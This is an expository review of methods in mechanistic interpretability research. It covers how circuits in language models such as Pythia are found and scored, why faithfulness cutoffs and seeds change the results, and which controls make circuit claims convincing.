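In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits in Pythia models throughout training. In one task, the prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the correct completion is "Mary". Each prompt had a corrupted partner in which Mary gives the drink, so the correct completion is "John". They ranked the edges by how much they estimated the output would change if each edge carried its value from the corrupted prompt. They then looked for the smallest set of top-ranked edges that kept at least 80% of the model's performance while all other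 edges carried corrupted values.

The usual name for the share of performance that a circuit keeps is faithfulness. Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, a study of models that predict protein sequences, define it as

$$F = \frac{L_{\text{circuit}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}{L_{\text{full}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Each $L$ is the average log-probability of the correct answer, measured with only the circuit intact, with every component corrupted, and with the full model intact. If the full model averages −0.5, the corrupted model −4.5 and the circuit −1.1, then $F$ is 85%, the cutoff that Pomerants and colleagues used. They repeated the search five times with different examples for finding and scoring the circuit, and analysed only the heads that the search selected consistently. In one model, these were 149 of 1,152 heads.

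This formula is unreliable before a model has learned the task, because the full and corrupted models score almost the same. If their average log-probabilities are −4.4 and −4.5, a change of 0.05 in the circuit's log-probability moves $F$ by 50 percentage points. Tigges and colleagues say that circuits from early checkpoints, where performance is poor, generally aren't meaningful. A circuit can therefore seem to appear at the jump only because it couldn't be scored reliably earlier.

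The score also depends on which connections (edges) researchers leave active during the test. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) scored the same circuits under two rules. The stricter rule kept only the edges that the search had selected, while the looser rule kept every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. The looser rule raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points because it restored edges that the search had removed.

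### How a cutoff can create a change

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, measured circuits by swapping answers. They ran a model on one prompt, replaced the outputs of a set of heads at the last token with those from a prompt that had a different answer, and checked whether the model now preferred the other answer. The success rate $\mu_S$ is the share of prompts on which this works for the set $S$. Circuit size is the number of heads in the smallest set whose success rate exceeds a cutoff $\tau$:

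$$M_\tau = \min\{|S| : \mu_S > \tau\}$$

Suppose the best single head in a network slowly becomes less important, while the best pair stays equally good.

| Checkpoint | Best single head | Best pair | Size at an 85% cutoff | Size at a 90% cutoff | Size at a 95% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 96% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 91% | 96% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 89% | 96% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 87% | 96% | 1 | 2 | 2 |

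The head loses two points at every step, but with a 90% cutoff the circuit appears to double in size between the second and third checkpoints. With the other two cutoffs, its size never changes. A pass/fail score has the same effect. The graded alternative is to plot the best success rate for each number of heads.

Real circuits can be just as sensitive to an arbitrary cutoff. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) looked for induction heads by dividing each head's attention to the correct earlier token by the attention that token would get if attention were spread evenly. In Pythia 1B, a cutoff of 50 on this ratio selected three heads, a cutoff of 30 selected six, and a cutoff of 10 selected eleven. In another model, OLMoE, cutoffs of 30 and 50 selected the same four heads, so the size of that circuit depends much less on the cutoff.

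Success rates close to a cutoff are also expensive to classify. He and colleagues prove a lower bound on the average number of trials needed to establish that a set clears the cutoff, with a chance of error of at most $\alpha$. For a set with success rate $\mu$, it is

$$n \geq \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\mu\log\frac{\mu}{\tau} + (1-\mu)\log\frac{1-\mu}{1-\tau}}$$

With a 90% cutoff and a 5% error rate, this comes to about 180 trials if the true success rate is 95%, 1,260 if it is 92%, and 5,200 if it is 91%. Researchers often use far fewer. He and colleagues simulated the common practice of estimating success rates from 100 prompts and found that it accepted 38% of claims that were false by half a percentage point. With 2,000 prompts, it still accepted 16%. Part of the problem is that the set that scores best among many candidates often does so by chance.

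### Several circuits in one network

Suppose either of two heads, A and B, can do a job alone. A program that removes unnecessary heads one at a time might test A first and discard it because removing it changes nothing. B is then essential, so the program keeps it. If the program tests B first, it keeps A instead.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that changing only the order in which a search tested the heads within each layer gave substantially different circuits at the same cutoff. According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), drawing new prompts of the same kind or rephrasing the existing ones can also change the circuit found.

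Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether such differences matter for what a circuit does. The task was to copy a word from earlier in a random sequence. They used five sets of words, four from different frequency bands and one mixed control, and searched for a circuit three times with each set in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. Rare words gave larger circuits with partly different edges, but the extra edges from one band also helped on the others, so the models may not handle rare words in a special way. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

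A test that finds no difference might be insensitive, so the researchers also trained small transformers to follow two rules: copy from the prompt after one cue, and recall a memorised pairing after another. In six of these models, removing components directly had confirmed that the rules used different parts of the network, and the method found circuits that differed in function in those six. This makes the negative result for Pythia much more convincing, although specialisation could still exist at individual token positions or in features inside a component.

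*Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a method for finding circuits in image models. When researchers repeat the search on the same network with new seeds, the circuits overlap by about 97%. The results are therefore repeatable for one trained network, but a second training run could still produce a network with a different circuit.

### Different heads after retraining

He and colleagues searched for circuits in ten runs of Pythia-160m that differed only in their seed. At the end of training, all ten were 91% to 99% accurate on the task with John and Mary. Replacing the output of the best single head switched the answer for 99.4% of prompts in one run, but for only 23.6% in another. Switching the answer for at least 90% of prompts took one head in two runs, two heads in four runs, and three heads in three runs. In the remaining run, no pair was enough, and the smallest set the search found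 had five heads.

Circuits also changed during training while accuracy barely moved. He and colleagues examined 161 pairs of successive checkpoints across four tasks, with accuracies in each pair differing by less than two points. The smallest sufficient set of heads they found changed size in 106 pairs. That count errs on the high side, because a change at any of three cutoffs was enough and the search could have missed a smaller set. In 33 of the 106 pairs, however, a single head was enough at one checkpoint and no single head was enough at the other. The researchers established this exactly by testing every head.

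The clearest case, which doesn't depend on a cutoff, comes from the most closely followed run. Accuracy on the John and Mary task stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards, while the best single head's success rate fell from a peak of 93% to 29%.

He and colleagues present this as evidence that equally accurate networks compute differently. That is right at the level of individual heads, but their intervention shows which heads carry the answer at the last token, not how the network computed it. Two networks could run the same algorithm even if, in the last step, one uses a single head to copy the right name and the other splits the copying among five.

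Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared heads without choosing a task. They trained 26 architectures, with 50 runs each for models of two to eight layers and five runs each for models of twelve layers. For each head $h$ in one run, they found the head in the same layer of another run with the most similar attention pattern, then averaged over the $N-1$ other runs:

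$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n}\max_{h'}\,\text{sim}(h,h'_n)$$

The similarity is 1 for identical patterns. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity across heads fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable, especially in deeper models. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that applies weight decay separately from the main update, made heads in deeper models clearly more stable with almost no effect on the loss.

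The score has no baseline for heads that do unrelated things. Attention is never negative, so even unrelated patterns can look fairly similar, and taking the best match raises the score further. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in early and late layers resemble others in the same layer of the same model more than heads in middle layers do. This makes a good match easier to find in early and late layers, which could explain part of the drop in scores in the middle layers.

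They also report that the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, is more stable than the heads. This would fit with different heads producing similar results. But they used a different similarity measure for the residual stream, so the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable.

### What persists when the heads change

Tigges and colleagues observed similar turnover but also tested whether the functions and the algorithm survived it. In Pythia-160m, one head began copying the correct name after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Another head predicted the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", but lost this role near the end of training, just as a head in a later layer took it up. Performance on the tasks remained stable.

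For the John and Mary task, the researchers worked out the algorithm in the finished model. Some heads detect which name has appeared twice. A second group uses this to steer the name-mover heads away from the repeated name, so that they copy the other one. Another group directly lowers the probability of the repeated name. To follow each step through training, the researchers disabled the heads responsible for it and divided the effect by the effect of disabling all the heads that could have contributed.

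These shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. They didn't shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles, and the steps were similar in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. There were small differences between models. For example, heads that detect repeated tokens play a part in the larger models but not in the smallest.

This is good evidence that an algorithm can outlast the heads that carry it out. It is compatible with He and colleagues' results for the same task and model size, because He and colleagues counted heads, while Tigges and colleagues followed functions and the connections between them. But with a share of just over half, a second method could have developed alongside the known one. Tigges and colleagues also applied the measure only after every type of head had appeared, so their results don't establish whether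 the algorithm formed suddenly. They warn that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms than the simple tasks they studied, and that they tested only one model family.

Some functions also develop at similar times across seeds. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) measured the strongest attention any head paid to the previous token, using nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. This attention rose at around step 1,000 at every size, but the layer containing the strongest head varied.

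In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) found the same combination in attention heads that link an ambiguous noun to the word that settles its meaning, as in "marinated lamb". Across nine seeds of Pythia-14M, this attention changed most between training steps 1,000 and 2,000. The strongest head was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the others.

In these results, a kind of attention appears at a similar time across seeds, but not necessarily in the same head. The timing is also less precise than it looks, because steps 1,000 and 2,000 are neighbouring checkpoints, so two seeds could have formed these heads almost 1,000 steps apart. Trott's curve follows the strongest head at each checkpoint, so it could stay smooth even if one head replaced another. Both comparisons across seeds measure where heads attend, without testing whether those heads affect the output.

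### Controls for a circuit claim

**Matched random heads.** Removing any few heads from an important layer might lower a score, so Xu compares each circuit with an equal number of other heads from the same layers. In a model with 51 million parameters that had learned to recall a code word, removing four heads from the first layer cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four other heads from that layer left it at 85%. Xu also removes all the heads in the chosen layers to see how far the score can fall.

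The random control has to remove heads from the same layers as the set being tested. Xu trained this model with six seeds, and the search selected different but partly overlapping sets of heads. In a second seed, the selected heads were in the last two layers, and removing them lowered accuracy from 53% to 27%. Removing the first seed's four heads from the second model lowered it to 25%, and Xu concludes that both models use those four. But the only random control for the second model removed heads from the last two layers. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so there is no obvious reason for the same four to matter in both models. Removing any four heads from the first layer might have lowered accuracy as much.

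A similar problem affects Xu's results for models with about 1 billion active parameters. In all three models, the previous-token circuits have the same control accuracies as the induction circuits, although the two kinds of circuit differ in size and layers, so the previous-token circuits probably have no matched control of their own.

In Pythia 1B, results varied so much with the choice of random heads that a single draw was nearly useless as a baseline. The intact model got 4% of Xu's induction prompts right, and removing the 11 heads above the lowest cutoff reduced this to zero. Removing the first matched set of random heads raised accuracy to 36%. Xu then drew eight more sets from the same trained model. Accuracy after removing each set averaged 8% but ranged from 0.65% to 28%, and Xu could not find a consistent explanation. In OLMo 1B, accuracy stayed between 0.75% and 1.95% across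 all nine draws, close to the intact model's 1%.

Xu recommends at least five draws when a control has a large or unexpected effect. Five draws give a rough idea of the spread but make a weak statistical test. If a circuit were no different from a random set, removing it would do more damage than removing any of the five control sets one time in six. Reducing that to one in 20 takes 19 draws. In Pythia 1B, removing the circuit did more damage than removing any of nine random sets, which would happen by chance one time in ten. A graded score would also help, because an accuracy of 4% can't fall much further.

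Researchers should choose a circuit on one set of prompts and test it on others, including some with a different structure. Rivière and Trott originally put the clarifying word immediately before the noun in every sentence. When they inserted words to make phrases such as "friendly sort of lamb", the head that had attended most strongly to the clarifying word in Pythia-14M attended mainly to "of", so it was acting largely as a previous-token head. Another head in the same layer still attended to "friendly". New sentences with the original structure would not have revealed this difference between the heads.

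Backup components can do the job of a removed head, as in Singh and colleagues' character-matching task. In Xu's code-word model, removing any one of the four first-layer heads lowered accuracy by at most 25 points, while removing all four lowered it by 69. Researchers therefore need to remove heads in groups and test how well the proposed circuit works when everything else is corrupted.

The importance of a head can depend on the checkpoint too. In Pythia-14M, removing one of the two heads that Rivière and Trott studied did more harm early in training, and removing the other did more harm later. They call this "passing the baton". Testing removal at only one checkpoint would have been misleading about either head's role.

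### What a changed or missing circuit means for a transition

Even if the heads in a circuit change at a jump, the computation may have stayed the same. A useful check is to find a circuit before the jump and another after it, then test each at the other's checkpoint, much as Bayat Makou and colleagues tested circuits across word frequencies. If the old circuit still works after the jump, the new one is not the only circuit that can produce the answer. If it fails, different heads may now be doing the same computation. Evidence for a new algorithm has to come from the steps of the computation, or from prompts on which the old and new methods would give different answers.

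Failing to find a circuit is also weak evidence that none has formed. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared their main search method with a faster one that scores edges separately. In Pythia models above 160 million parameters, the faster method's circuits recovered 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while circuits of matched size from the main method recovered 79% to 99%. Someone who used only the faster method could have concluded that these models had no small circuit for copying.

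A circuit can be even harder to find before it affects the score. Nanda and colleagues could detect the growing circuit for modular addition because they already knew the finished algorithm. Failing to find a circuit is stronger evidence that it is absent if the same search, at the same cutoff, can find a circuit of similar strength that researchers deliberately trained into a model.
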